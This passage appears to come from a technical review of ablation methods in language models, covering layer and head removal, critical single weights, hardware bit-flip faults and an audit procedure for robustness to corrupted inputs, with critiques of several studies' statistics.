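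Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation does harm. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model process the input as a different text or gives it contradictory signals. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use values that do not depend on the current input, so each amounts to a constant or a random mixture of constants. The average loss of a mixture cannot be lower than the loss of the best single constant. That constant also supplies no information about the input, so any loss beyond what it causes must come from spoofing.

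They measured this in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP sublayer one at a time. The middle column below gives the loss under the optimal constant as a share of the loss under each method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

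| Replacement value | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the loss under zero ablation therefore came from inserting the zero. The figures cover one small model and one narrow task, but they are a good reason not to rank components by zero ablation alone.

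Both the loss and the constant in optimal ablation need care in a robustness test. The loss above compares the ablated model with the intact model even when the intact model is wrong, so a component whose removal corrects an error would count as useful. Finding components that carry damage requires scoring against the correct answer instead. The constant depends on the inputs used to find it. If an experimenter fits one constant on clean text and another on corrupted text, the interaction contrast will mix the component's effect with the difference between the constants.

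Experimenters can sometimes check directly whether a side effect of removing a component caused the damage. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) studies layers that update some of their own weights as they process text. Removing the prediction term from this update raised perplexity by 2.93% in a model with 760 million parameters. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better.) The removal also changed the length of the update. When the researchers rescaled the remaining update to the original length, perplexity still rose by 2.83%, so the change in length explained very little of the damage.

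After switching off some experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the experimenter must decide how to weight the outputs of the rest. Using a different weighting rule from the one in training can cause severe damage, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of removing the experts. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports that models with mismatched rules had high perplexity and scored near chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Its figures imply that, with half the experts off and a mismatched rule, perplexity rose about 29,000-fold in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1,500-fold in OLMoE.

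### Removing half of a hybrid model

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested whether two small hybrid models need both ordinary attention and the less compute-intensive mechanism they combine with it.

Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, 18 with linear attention and 6 with full attention. The researchers removed each group by replacing its layers with identity skips, which also removed the MLP sublayers in those layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each running a Mamba-2 path and an attention path in parallel. In this model, the researchers set one path's output to zero and left the MLPs in place. They warn against comparing the size of the damage between the two models, since the interventions differ.

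The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a passage), as well as perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, intact | 48.9 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Without linear attention | 25.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 268,337 |
| Without full attention | 21.4 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 625 |
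| Falcon-H1, intact | 56.8 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 5.6 |
| Without Mamba-2 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 26.5 | 295 |
| Without attention | 22.8 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 17.7 |

On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, every ablation reduced accuracy to near or below the 25% expected from guessing. These scores show that both models need both mechanisms, but not which mechanism matters more. On HellaSwag and perplexity, which do show a difference, removing the mechanism that uses less compute did more harm in each model. In Falcon, perplexity rose 53-fold without Mamba-2 and 3.2-fold without attention.

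The comparison within Qwen is uneven because removing 18 of its 24 layers would do more harm than removing the other 6, even if all the layers were alike. Falcon is better for comparing mechanisms because both of its paths run in every block.

The position of the removed components also mattered. Removing Mamba-2 from the first third of Falcon's blocks lowered MMLU from 56.8% to 25.5%, while removing it from the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. Attention showed a similar decline in importance with depth. But removing Mamba-2 from the last third also took the maths score from 40% to 16%, so the late blocks were not simply redundant. (The researchers used only 50 maths questions for these tests.)

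### Testing the random control

Borobia and colleagues used matched random controls to separate the effect of losing a particular mechanism from the effect of losing that many layers. They removed the same number of randomly chosen layers from Qwen and repeated this five times when measuring perplexity.

Five trials that each removed 6 random layers had a mean perplexity of 41,154. Most of that came from one trial, which removed layer 0, the first layer in the model, and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, lower than the 625 that resulted from removing the 6 attention layers. The researchers compared 625 with the five-trial mean and took the difference as a sign that removing attention layers does less damage than removing arbitrary ones.

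Without that trial, the order reverses, and removing the attention layers does almost twice as much damage as removing 6 random layers (625 against 350). The researchers called for caution because of the high variance, which they attributed to layer 0. But they still reported the 66-fold ratio, which depends entirely on that trial.

Averaging the perplexities contributes to the problem because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so one very bad trial dominates the mean. Averaging the five losses and then converting to perplexity would give at most about 1,250, twice 625.

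A random set of 6 layers out of 24 has a one in four chance of including layer 0, so there was about a 24% chance that none of the five trials would include it. In that case, the paper would probably have reported the opposite result. Layer 0 uses linear attention, so the attention group could never contain it. A better control for that group would draw from the other 23 layers, or match the depth of the removed layers as well as their number.

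The random-removal control varies less for the larger group. Removing 18 random layers gave a mean perplexity of 1,748,920 with a standard deviation of 766,270, while removing the 18 linear-attention layers gave 268,337. Layer 0 cannot explain this gap, because the linear-attention group always includes it. The model is broken in all these cases, though. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is a few hundred thousand at most. A perplexity of 1.7 million means the model is confidently predicting wrong tokens, which spoofing explains better than missing information does.

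The researchers repeated the random removals on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a plain transformer with 24 layers. Removing 6 random layers multiplied its perplexity by about 641,000, compared with about 5,400 for the hybrid. They suggest that hybrids tolerate random removal better, perhaps because the surviving mechanism in nearby layers compensates. But the hybrid's figure comes from the same five trials, and it would be about 46 without the trial that removed layer 0. The plain transformer's figure could depend just as heavily on how many of its trials removed a critical early layer. The two models are also from different generations and were trained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of mixing mechanisms.

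Averaged over five tests, Qwen scored 20.2% without its linear-attention layers and 19.9% without 18 randomly chosen layers, removed as a control. Both scores are so near the floor that accuracy cannot show whether the two removals did similar damage.

### Deleting layers and heads

In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that trained residual networks for images still work after a single layer is deleted, while convolutional networks without skip connections do not, as recounted in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Early work on language models concentrated on attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from trained transformers and found that many made little difference.

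In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) extended this to whole layers and MLP sublayers in image transformers. They could remove any single block except the first without much loss of accuracy. When they removed several at random, larger models lost less accuracy, but models trained on more images lost more, perhaps because they made fuller use of their layers.

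Language models also tolerate the loss of most single layers. In the *Tuned Lens* experiments, only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. "Robustness" in that title means tolerance of internal damage on ordinary inputs. Removing layers can still have a noticeable effect. In *No Free Swap* (2026), removing one of three middle or early layers from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5% to 6.5%, and removing two raised it by 11.8%.

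Removing the same type of sublayer affects image and language models differently. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing attention hurt image transformers more than removing the same number of MLPs, and noted that the opposite seemed true of language models. Later results for Llama 2 7B in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) fit this. The intact model averaged 54.3% over four tests. The average fell to 41.3% with only 66% of the full layers, but only to 52.4% with all the MLPs and 66% of the attention sublayers.

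The same experiment shows why a higher score on one benchmark after a component is removed is weak evidence that the component was harming the model. Removing a third of the model's layers raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.8% to 46.9% but lowered its ARC score from 53.1% to 32.0%. A badly damaged model may do better on TruthfulQA simply because it no longer tends to choose popular falsehoods, which could also explain Falcon's gain without Mamba-2.

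The first layers stand out in nearly all of these studies. In Qwen3.5, Borobia and colleagues found that layer 0 changed the residual stream by 1.98 times the length of the vector entering the layer, while the other layers averaged about 0.5. Skipping layer 0 therefore leaves out most of what later layers normally receive. Across Qwen's layers, this relative change correlated with the accuracy lost after removal (0.55), but the most damaging single removal was attention layer 15.

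Early layers are also sensitive to changes much gentler than skipping them. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) replaced an MLP sublayer with the linear function that best imitated it. Doing this in an early block raised perplexity by only 0.77 in GPT-2 but by 16.2 in a Llama model. The researchers found that a replacement could match the block's output almost perfectly and still ruin the model, because later layers are sensitive to small early errors.

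They also trained the replacements further inside the model, as developers often do when they shrink models. GPT-2 with the linear replacement then had a perplexity 6.9 below the original model's, but when they gave the original block the same extra training, perplexity fell by 20.7. Without that comparison, the first result might suggest that the original block was useless or even harmful. An ablation followed by retraining needs this control because the benefit of the extra training will otherwise hide the damage from the removal.

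### Damaging the weights

Instead of removing a component, an experimenter can change its weights slightly and see how much the model suffers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, asked how bad the worst small change could be. For weights $w$, a change $a$ and the model's loss $L$, they look for

$$\max_a \; L(w+a)-L(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|a\|_p=\epsilon,\;\; \|a\|_0\le n$$

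The first condition fixes the size of the change, and the second allows at most $n$ weights to change. They estimated the worst case from the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. When $\epsilon$ limits the change to each weight separately, this amounts to applying FGSM to the $n$ weights with the largest gradients.

In a German-to-English translation transformer, randomly changing 100 weights by 1 each lowered the translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations) from 35.33 to 35.25. Gradient-guided changes of the same number and size lowered it to 0. The model's tolerance of random damage was therefore almost no guide to the worst case, just as corruption robustness can be a poor guide to adversarial robustness.

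Sun and colleagues then attacked one kind of component at a time, changing at most ten weights. Normalisation layers were the most sensitive, while embeddings and attention were relatively robust. In the translation model's decoder, the upper layers were more vulnerable than the lower ones. The result for normalisation partly reflects how the test works, because equal changes to different components do not disturb the model equally. One normalisation weight rescales a whole dimension of the stream at every position, whereas one weight in an attention matrix affects a single connection.

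Removing a single weight can disable a model with billions of weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy over seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. As a control, they removed 7,000 other large weights, including some larger than the critical one, and accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

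The critical weights the researchers found are all in the down-projection, the second matrix of the MLP sublayer. They are usually in one of the first few layers, although the researchers' list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. In Llama-7B, the weight multiplies a large value and creates one of the massive activations that Sun et al. described. The residual stream carries this activation through all the later layers. Removing the weight shrinks the activation by 75%, and the model starts to give more probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

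Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the weight and restoring the large activation. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. However, on two of the seven tests, the restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%. Either way, the large activation accounts for only part of the weight's effect.

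Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. Perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold in OLMo-7B, yet its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Picking the likeliest of four given answers requires much less than writing text. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect, and the researchers conclude that not all models have such critical weights. Their conclusion is weakened by a difference in method, because they tested the first five models at positions already identified from activation spikes but searched the others by weight size alone. The critical weight in Llama-7B was not the largest, so a search by size could have missed critical weights in the other models.

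Other researchers have found that importance is similarly concentrated in larger units. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024), zeroing a top-ranked dimension in the attention layers of LLaMA-2 gave a perplexity of 9.73, compared with 6.47 for a random dimension. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal to the models that have them.

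### Hardware faults

Computer engineers study damage to weights because a faulty chip or memory cell can flip a bit. A floating-point number has one sign bit, several exponent bits that set its scale, and mantissa bits that hold its digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit can change a number by many orders of magnitude. In one case from *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into $6.8\times10^{37}$.

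The type of bit often matters more than the component that contains it. In *RangeGuard* (2026), errors in sign and mantissa bits did little harm until they affected about one bit in 100,000, while exponent errors caused catastrophic failures at rates as low as one in a trillion. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that faults injected during the training of a small language model had a measurable effect only in exponent bits. Studies that compare components by injecting faults therefore have to use the same bit positions in each.

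A single random bit flip usually has little effect. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which covers three models and 13 tasks, one flip lowered average accuracy by at most about 4 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on maths and coding. A flip in a stored weight harmed long answers more than one in a temporary calculation, because the model reuses the damaged weight for every token. The faults seemed to have almost no effect on multilingual tests, but this is another floor effect, because the models already performed poorly there.

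The GPU study also compared components in six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Its vulnerability score is the share of disturbed component outputs that led to a wrong final output. The final matrix, which turns the residual stream into token scores, scored highest in every model, with more than 18% in the smallest Qwen3 model. Attention and MLP sublayers scored around 3% to 6%, and normalisation generally scored below 2%.

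This ranking puts normalisation last, while Sun and colleagues put it first. The two results are compatible, because Sun and colleagues searched for the most harmful change to stored weights, whereas the GPU study injected random faults into single calculations. An error in the final matrix goes straight into the token scores, with no later layer to absorb it. Depth may also matter for random faults. In *GoldenTransformer* (2025), GPT-2 mostly tolerated mantissa flips, but faults in early layers sometimes did disproportionate harm.

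### From clean inputs to corrupted ones

The most sensitive part of a model therefore depends on the kind of damage. It is the first layer when experimenters delete layers, an early down-projection when they remove single weights, normalisation when they search for the worst change, and the final matrix when faults occur at random. In each case the experimenters damaged the model but left the text unchanged, so they measured only $S_{\text{clean}} - S^{-k}_{\text{clean}}$, one of the two losses in the interaction contrast. This measurement is enough to make a component a candidate for the critical group, but not to determine whether the component protects the model against typos or spreads the errors they cause.

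The parts at the top of these rankings may be the hardest to test further, because a model without layer 0 or its critical weight may already score as low as possible on clean questions. The parts at the bottom, such as a late layer or an attention head whose removal barely affects performance, are easier to test. They could well include a component that protects against corruption, since such a component may do little on ordinary text.

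## Removing components while the input is corrupted

Measuring the second half of the interaction contrast requires removing components while the model processes corrupted text. Few researchers have done this, and fewer have included the controls that make the results easy to interpret.

### The audit step by step

The audit needs a set of questions with known answers, a way of corrupting them, and a list of components to test.

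1. Make corrupted versions of each question without changing its correct answer. Set aside some questions, and at least one type of corruption, for the last step.
2. Run the intact model on the clean and corrupted versions.
3. Switch off one component, or one group of components, and run the model on the same inputs again. Use the same replacement value for clean and corrupted inputs.
4. Compute the loss on clean inputs, the loss on corrupted inputs and the interaction contrast.
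5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many random groups of the same size, drawn from similar depths in the model.
6. Take the components whose contrasts stand out from the random ones and test them again on the questions and corruptions set aside in step 1.

Since every question appears in all four conditions, the experimenter can compute the contrast one question at a time. Let $s_i(x_i)$ be 1 if the intact model answers clean question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, let $\tilde{x}_i$ be the corrupted version, and let $s_i^{-k}$ be the score without component $k$:

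$$D_i(k) = \big[s_i(\tilde{x}_i) - s_i^{-k}(\tilde{x}_i)\big] - \big[s_i(x_i) - s_i^{-k}(x_i)\big]$$

The interaction contrast $I(k)$ is the average of $D_i(k)$ over all questions. A question that the model gets right in all four conditions, or wrong in all four, contributes zero. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore add less noise than they would if the clean and corrupted sets contained different questions.

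Heavy corruption makes it difficult to keep the correct answer unchanged (step 1). Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, protected the answer choices and corrupted only the question. After they replaced half the text with function words, a question about which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands began "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them". A reader could perhaps guess the answer from the options (dry palms and three kinds of wet or greasy palms), but most of the question is gone.

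Typos also split words into more tokens, and a component might respond to the splitting rather than the misspelling. To separate the two, Tsuji and colleagues made a third version of each definition, with words spelt correctly but split into more tokens, such as "young" into "y" and "oung". They used these inputs to choose neurons. Running the ablations on these inputs as well would show whether a component protects against misspelt words or fragmented ones.

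The experimenter should also test several severities, because which type of corruption does more harm can depend on the severity. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-2's loss on ordinary text, which was 3.9 without corruption. Replacing 5% of the characters raised it to 6.1, and replacing 5% of the tokens raised it to 4.8. At 30%, token replacement did more harm, with a loss of 8.6 against 7.2 for character replacement. Replacing 50% of the characters gave a lower loss (6.7) than replacing 30%.

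The random groups in step 5 do little damage in some models and a lot in others. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out three chosen heads in a Gemma model reduced the researchers' ability to steer its answers by 19.8%, compared with 0.3% for the same number of random heads. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral's accuracy fell sharply whether the researchers ablated heads with an identified role or heads without one. One random group is rarely enough, because the damage can vary widely between groups. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on the GSM8K maths test by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

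The last step is to measure the highest-ranked components again on texts that were not used to rank them. An experimenter who tests hundreds of components and reports the largest contrast has partly selected for luck, so the contrast will usually shrink on new data. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) therefore remeasured its ten highest-ranked heads on 60 new texts.

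### A partial audit of ten models

The typo experiment by Tsuji and colleagues comes closest to this procedure. In ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, they chose neurons by their activity on 100 definitions, tested the ablations on the remaining definitions (4,900 for most models), and included a random control. They published the scores but no contrasts. The table below gives contrasts calculated from those scores, in percentage points, for the nine models other than Gemma 2 2B.

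| Model | Loss, clean | Loss, misspelt | Contrast | Contrast, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 | 23 | −4 | −1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 11 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 14 | −3 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16 | 21 | +5 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 | 12 | −2 | −2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8 | 13 | +5 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7 | 11 | +4 | −1 |

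Tsuji and colleagues described the results as consistent across models because removing the typo neurons lowered accuracy on both clean and misspelt definitions in every model. But the models differed in which accuracy fell more. In the Gemma and Llama models, accuracy fell at least as much on clean definitions as on misspelt ones. In three of the four Qwen models, it fell more on misspelt definitions, which suggests the neurons help protect against typos. The Qwen result also holds in relative terms, since the 32B model kept 93% of its accuracy on clean definitions and 89% on misspelt ones.

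The positive contrasts are more striking because starting at 100% on clean definitions pushes the contrast down, and none of the random ablations produced a contrast above zero. But the researchers rounded the scores to whole points, so each contrast could be off by as much as 1.5. They also ran each ablation only once, with one random set of neurons. The 7B model does not fit the pattern. Repeating the Qwen experiments with new typos and many random sets would take little compute and would help show whether these neurons are protective.

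The same researchers tried this with attention heads, but the control failed. In Gemma 2 27B, removing 22 heads that responded to typos lowered clean accuracy to 69%, while removing 22 random heads lowered it to 35%. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a random 1.5% of the heads (about 15) lowered accuracy to 9%, even though removing five random heads from the same model did little damage in the GSM8K experiment. The larger number of heads may explain this, or the single random draw may have included a critical early head. The replacement value may also have contributed. The researchers set the heads' attention scores to zero, which silences a head if done after the scores become weights, but makes it attend equally to everything if done before.

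### Maths problems with changed names and numbers

*Fragile Reasoning* instead starts with problems that a model gets wrong after a change of wording, and looks for a component whose removal restores the correct answer. The researchers used 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K. In 341 pairs they changed the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of the numbers, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the variant.

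| Model | Flips, all pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The rates for number formats are surprisingly high. They appear to be shares of all pairs, including those where the model failed on the original, because the 305 Mistral failures in a later experiment are 45.1% of 677. If so, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number group. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured 59.6% on GSM8K for the next version of that model. If the two versions are about equally good, the new formats turned nearly every correct answer into a wrong one. A scoring problem could have contributed, for instance if the new wording led the model to add units to its answers and an exact comparison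 marked them wrong. Counting flips also overstates the fall in accuracy, since it leaves out problems that a model solved only in the new wording.

To see when the two runs part ways, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer and shows which token the model would predict from there. The top prediction changed sooner for flips than for stable pairs, at layer 9.1 instead of 11.6 on average in Mistral, 13.0 instead of 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 instead of 19.5 in Qwen. They also counted how often the gap between the two runs grew from one layer to the next. This predicted flips only modestly, with an AUC of 0.68 in Mistral, 0.59 in Llama and 0.56 in Qwen. (AUC is the chance that a random failure receives a higher risk score than a random success, so 0.5 is guessing.)

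The activation patching counts given earlier for this study (43 answers recovered in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen) cover the first 60 flips in each model. The researchers patched one layer at a time, at the positions where the original and altered texts differed. They inferred that the damage passes through a bottleneck in Llama and spreads along many paths in Mistral and Qwen.

The two low counts may partly reflect problems with the patching itself. Copying the clean values at every layer should reproduce the clean run, so it should fix nearly all failures. When Labiosa and colleagues did this for typos in GSM8K, it fixed 90% in Llama-3-8B but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in Mistral. They treated anything below 80% as too unreliable for firm conclusions. *Fragile Reasoning* reports no such check. Changing "60%" to "60 percent" can also change the number of tokens, so the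 copied values may be inserted at the wrong words.

### Recovery after removing a sublayer

The researchers also zeroed the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time and checked whether the model now answered correctly. They counted a failure as recovered if removing the sublayer in any single layer fixed it. Removing an MLP recovered 46 of 60 failures in Llama, 29 in Qwen and 21 in Mistral. Removing attention recovered 24 in Qwen and 27 in Mistral, and the rate in Llama was also high.

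The researchers used these results to define three types of failure. A failure type is localized if patching recovers more than half of the cases. If patching recovers fewer than a tenth, the type is distributed when removing attention recovers more cases than removing MLPs, and entangled when removing MLPs recovers more. They classified Llama's failures as localized, Mistral's as distributed and Qwen's as entangled. Removing attention recovered 27 failures in Mistral and 24 in Qwen, while removing MLPs recovered 21 and 29. Differences this small could easily arise by chance in samples of 60. The researchers also derived the types from the same three models that they then classified.

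The recovery counts have a more basic problem, which is that each failure gets many chances to recover. Suppose that removing a sublayer fixes a wrong answer by luck with probability $p$, independently in each of $L$ layers. The share of failures that at least one removal fixes is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the formula gives 43% at a luck rate of $p = 2\%$, or about 26 of 60 failures. The observed counts were 24 for attention and 29 for MLPs, so a luck rate of around 2% would be enough to produce them even if no component carried the damage.

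A rate of 2% is plausible, because almost any removal changes what a model writes, and a new attempt at a maths problem is sometimes right. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), removing one head at a time from Qwen3.5-2B changed its answer to one task for 335 of the 336 heads. Labiosa and colleagues found that patching random values into Qwen2.5-14B recovered 20.5% of failures on misspelt maths problems.

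However, independent luck does not explain everything in the data. *Fragile Reasoning* also gives the average number of layers whose removal fixed a failure.

| Model | Layers | Attention layers that worked | Share | MLP layers that worked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.13 | 3.5% | 0.78 | 2.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 5.78 | 18.1% | 4.95 | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1.75 | 6.3% | 2.15 | 7.7% |

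In Qwen, 7.7% of MLP removals succeeded. If the successes were independent, about 89% of failures would have had at least one, but only 48% did. The successes clustered, averaging more than four per recovered failure, with none for the other 31. One possible explanation is that damage passes through several of the removed layers. Another is that the right and wrong answers were nearly tied in some failures, so any disturbance could change the outcome. In that case, the successes would reflect the problem more than the component removed.

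Adding a random disturbance of the same size would separate these explanations. For each failure and each layer, the experimenter would add to the residual stream a random vector with the same norm as the output that the ablation deletes, and count recoveries by the same rule. If random vectors also recover about 29 of 60 failures in Qwen, the ablation result gives no evidence that MLPs carry the damage. If they recover far fewer, the experimenter can look for the responsible layer by picking the one whose ablation recovers the most of 30 failures and testing it on the other 30, where each failure has only one chance to recover. The experimenter also has to check how the ablation affects the original problems, as with any removal that seems to help.

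### Repairs guided by the failure types

The researchers tested their three types by trying to repair the failures. In one method, they fine-tuned only the layers identified in the earlier tests. In the other, they computed a steering vector, the average difference between the residual stream on original and altered problems, and added it back while the model ran.

| Model | Fine-tuning chosen layers | Steering vector |
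|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25 of 222 (11.3%) | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 305 (4.9%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |

A third method, which edits a single MLP weight matrix, made Qwen slightly worse. The researchers had predicted that localized failures would be the easiest to repair, and the results follow that order. But Llama's lead over Qwen is only 5 points, with a standard error of about 3, and no one applied the same repairs to randomly chosen layers.

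The earlier ablations offer a rough baseline. Zeroing a random attention sublayer in Llama would have fixed 18.1% of the 60 failures on average, more than either repair. Zeroing a random MLP in Qwen would have fixed 7.7% on average, about the same as the repairs. The samples differ, and the researchers may have scored the answers differently in the two experiments. Even so, the repairs don't clearly do better than zeroing a random component, so they are weak evidence that the tests had found the right layers.

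### Switching off heads in a small model

Garg and Beck studied answers that survive corruption of the input. They tested five released models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, that have attention but no MLPs. The small models learned to continue number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. They never saw a corrupted sequence in training but still tolerated some corruption. When zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, the 10-layer model predicted the next number correctly 94.9% of the time.

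Garg and Beck ablated only the 10-layer model. They disabled 4, 6 or all 8 heads in each layer in turn and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Heads disabled in one layer | 10% of numbers corrupted | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 67.0 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 95.0 | 68.3 | 18.9 |
| 6 | 93.9 | 65.3 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 65.0 | 22.5 |

Accuracy stayed within 4 points of the intact model's throughout, and disabling more heads did not consistently lower it further. Garg and Beck concluded that recovery does not depend on the heads of any one layer. Heads in other layers may perform the same function, but two features of the experiment also make a small effect likely.

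One is the replacement. Garg and Beck did not silence the heads. They made each one attend equally to the current token and all earlier tokens, so the head at position $i$ produced

$$o_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information that the head can copy from position $j$. This removes the head's ability to select some positions over others. The head still passes on an average of everything so far, which in a number sequence could indicate roughly how large the numbers are. Unlike zero or a mean over other inputs, this replacement depends on the current input. The experiment therefore tests whether the model needs a layer's selective attention, and it could survive that test while still needing the layer's attention output.

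The results are also averaged over layers, which could hide a large effect in one of them. If disabling all 8 heads lowered accuracy by 20 points in one layer and had no effect in the other nine, the average would fall by 2 points, which is the drop in the table at 30% corruption, from 67.0 to 65.0. The table does show that accuracy at 10% corruption did not fall to zero for any layer, because the average could not then have been above 90%. The published standard deviations match the spread of individual right and wrong answers, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for an accuracy $p$, so they carry no information about differences between layers. Publishing the ten separate accuracies would show whether the drop is concentrated in one layer.

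The table also lacks a row for clean sequences with disabled heads. Without it, nobody can compute the interaction contrast or distinguish a head that helps only with corrupted numbers from one that helps with all numbers.

### Predicting failure and training for corruption

Garg and Beck studied the released models by patching and by measuring the residual stream. Patching had the most effect at the corrupted words in early layers. In later layers, the effect shifted to the intact words and finally to the position where the model predicts the answer. They also compared the actual change in the correct answer's score with a linear extrapolation from the clean run. The extrapolation was less accurate when the model failed than when it recovered, so failures occur where the later layers respond less predictably to the corruption.

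A simple classifier could often predict a failure before the model had written anything, with a mean AUC of 0.78. Garg and Beck trained it on the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of the corrupted prompt. Flagging the 10% of prompts it rated riskiest caught 16% to 33% of the failures, depending on the model, and 58% to 77% of the flagged prompts did lead to failures. A developer could use such a warning to ask the user to repeat a garbled question.

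Part of the 0.78 may reflect how heavily the prompts were corrupted, because this test pooled prompts with 10% to 100% corruption, and heavier corruption causes more failures. The classifier finds information in the first layer that correlates with failure, but only an intervention could show that the layer carries the damage and causes the failure.

Garg and Beck made the small 10-layer model much more robust by fine-tuning it on sequences with half the numbers set to zero, with the original sequences as targets. Before fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Afterwards, it didn't fall that far until 90% were corrupted. Accuracy on clean input barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.7%, but training with 90% corruption instead reduced it to 60.0%. In Llama-3-8B, training on corrupted text generally helped, most clearly when the model had to find an answer in a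 passage, but no single level of corruption was best for every task.

Fine-tuning more than doubled the 10-layer model's tolerance of corruption by changing only its weights. An audit therefore applies to one set of weights, and a developer who fine-tunes a model has to repeat the audit.

### Models above 30 billion parameters

A few preprint searches in October 2026 found no study in which researchers removed components from a model with more than 30 billion parameters under several types of corruption, each at several severities. The searches were too few to show that none exists. The closest study they found is Tsuji and colleagues' experiment on Qwen 2.5 32B, which used only one type of corruption, typos. The researchers examined how neurons respond to 16 typos but ran the ablations with only one typo per definition.

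Garg and Beck tested a wider range of corrupted inputs than this experiment, with four types of corruption at six severities on Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, but they removed no components. Chan and colleagues tested six types of corruption at several severities on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They intervened on individual heads only in the smallest GPT-2 model, with two types of corruption at one severity, and they restored clean values instead of removing the heads.

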